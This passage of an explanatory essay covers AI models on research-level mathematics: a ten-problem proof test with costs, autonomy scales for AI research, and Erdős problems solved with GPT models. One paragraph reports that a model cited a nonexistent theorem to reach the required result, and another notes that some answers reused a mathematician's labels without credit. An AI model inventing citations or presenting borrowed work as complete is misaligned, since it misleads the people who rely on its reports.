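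The organizers also tried the problems on several good models beforehand, for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the final ten. They dropped one candidate because a model's answer reduced it to a published result. This selection favored problems that models fail to solve, the opposite of a company's list of successes.

OpenAI supplied one prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the organizers used it unchanged on every problem. The prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations, and told the model to work very hard and not return until it had one. It contained no mathematics except the problem itself. This is close to a test of the stronger claim from the start of the dispute, that one prompt works for every task.

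| System | Proofs that passed, out of 10 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot, a harness from UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the single prompt | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, a harness from Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

The general prompt worked for half the problems. ProofCouncil and Moonshot both relied mainly on the same model, so their elaborate harnesses added few solutions and cost many times more. But ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT alone didn't, and a technical fault kept it from answering one that ChatGPT solved. Momus used a different model, and errors interrupted its run.

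Even under these rules, the systems got some help from people through the mathematical literature. Problem 2, written by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on a theorem he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some of their answers reused his labels without crediting him for the argument. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. By contrast, ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a different approach from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result.

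In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. On one of them, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that doesn't exist and deduced the required result from it. ProofCouncil described its own answer to the same problem as incomplete. Telling a model not to answer until it has a complete proof may encourage it to invent one, but the two systems differed in too many ways for this comparison to establish that.

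### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have also proposed scales of how much of a project an AI did by itself. The highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) is "AI as Research Associate". A person brings a question or an idea and outlines a plan, and the AI carries out the work while the person periodically checks it and changes its priorities. The cycle double cover prompt fits the first part well, since OpenAI chose the question and planned how to organize the search. Price outlined no plan, but the scale has no higher level for his run.

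*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades autonomy on six levels, from 0 to 5, based on how much people intervene. At level 3 the AI chooses and runs experiments within a question that someone else has set, and at level 4 it also formulates smaller questions within a broad field. The scale keeps autonomy separate from how well a system performs, how widely its abilities apply and how often it makes mistakes. A system that proves one theorem without help and fails on the next hundred could be highly autonomous but very unreliable.

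A single level still doesn't show who did what. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) rates four stages of a project separately, and warns against using the ratings to assign credit. Separate ratings suit Price's problem better, because Erdős and his colleagues formulated the question, GPT-5.4 Pro found the solution, and mathematicians checked it and wrote it up clearly. But none of these ratings includes the number of failed attempts, which a forecast also needs.

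### From one open problem to the next

A proof such as the one Price received is strong evidence that a model can find a method without being given it, but much weaker evidence that the model will do so for another problem of the same age or fame. Sutherland suspects that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and that some famous problems therefore have easy solutions nobody has found. If so, companies that search through long lists of open problems will solve those problems first.

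The problems closest to Price's allow a more direct check. Alexeev and colleagues report that a similar unaided run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved another conjecture by Erdős and the same two colleagues, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. For a new proof of an older theorem about primitive sets, the model needed people to contribute the chain of divisors and two of the supporting results.

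Problem 858 on Bloom's website also concerns sets of whole numbers with restrictions on which may divide which. In a comment on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, the person who solved it with GPT-5.4 Pro called it the cleanest application of the ideas from Price's problem. The same model had found the method, which was public by then, but a single prompt still wasn't enough. The solution took a long exchange with several copies of the model.
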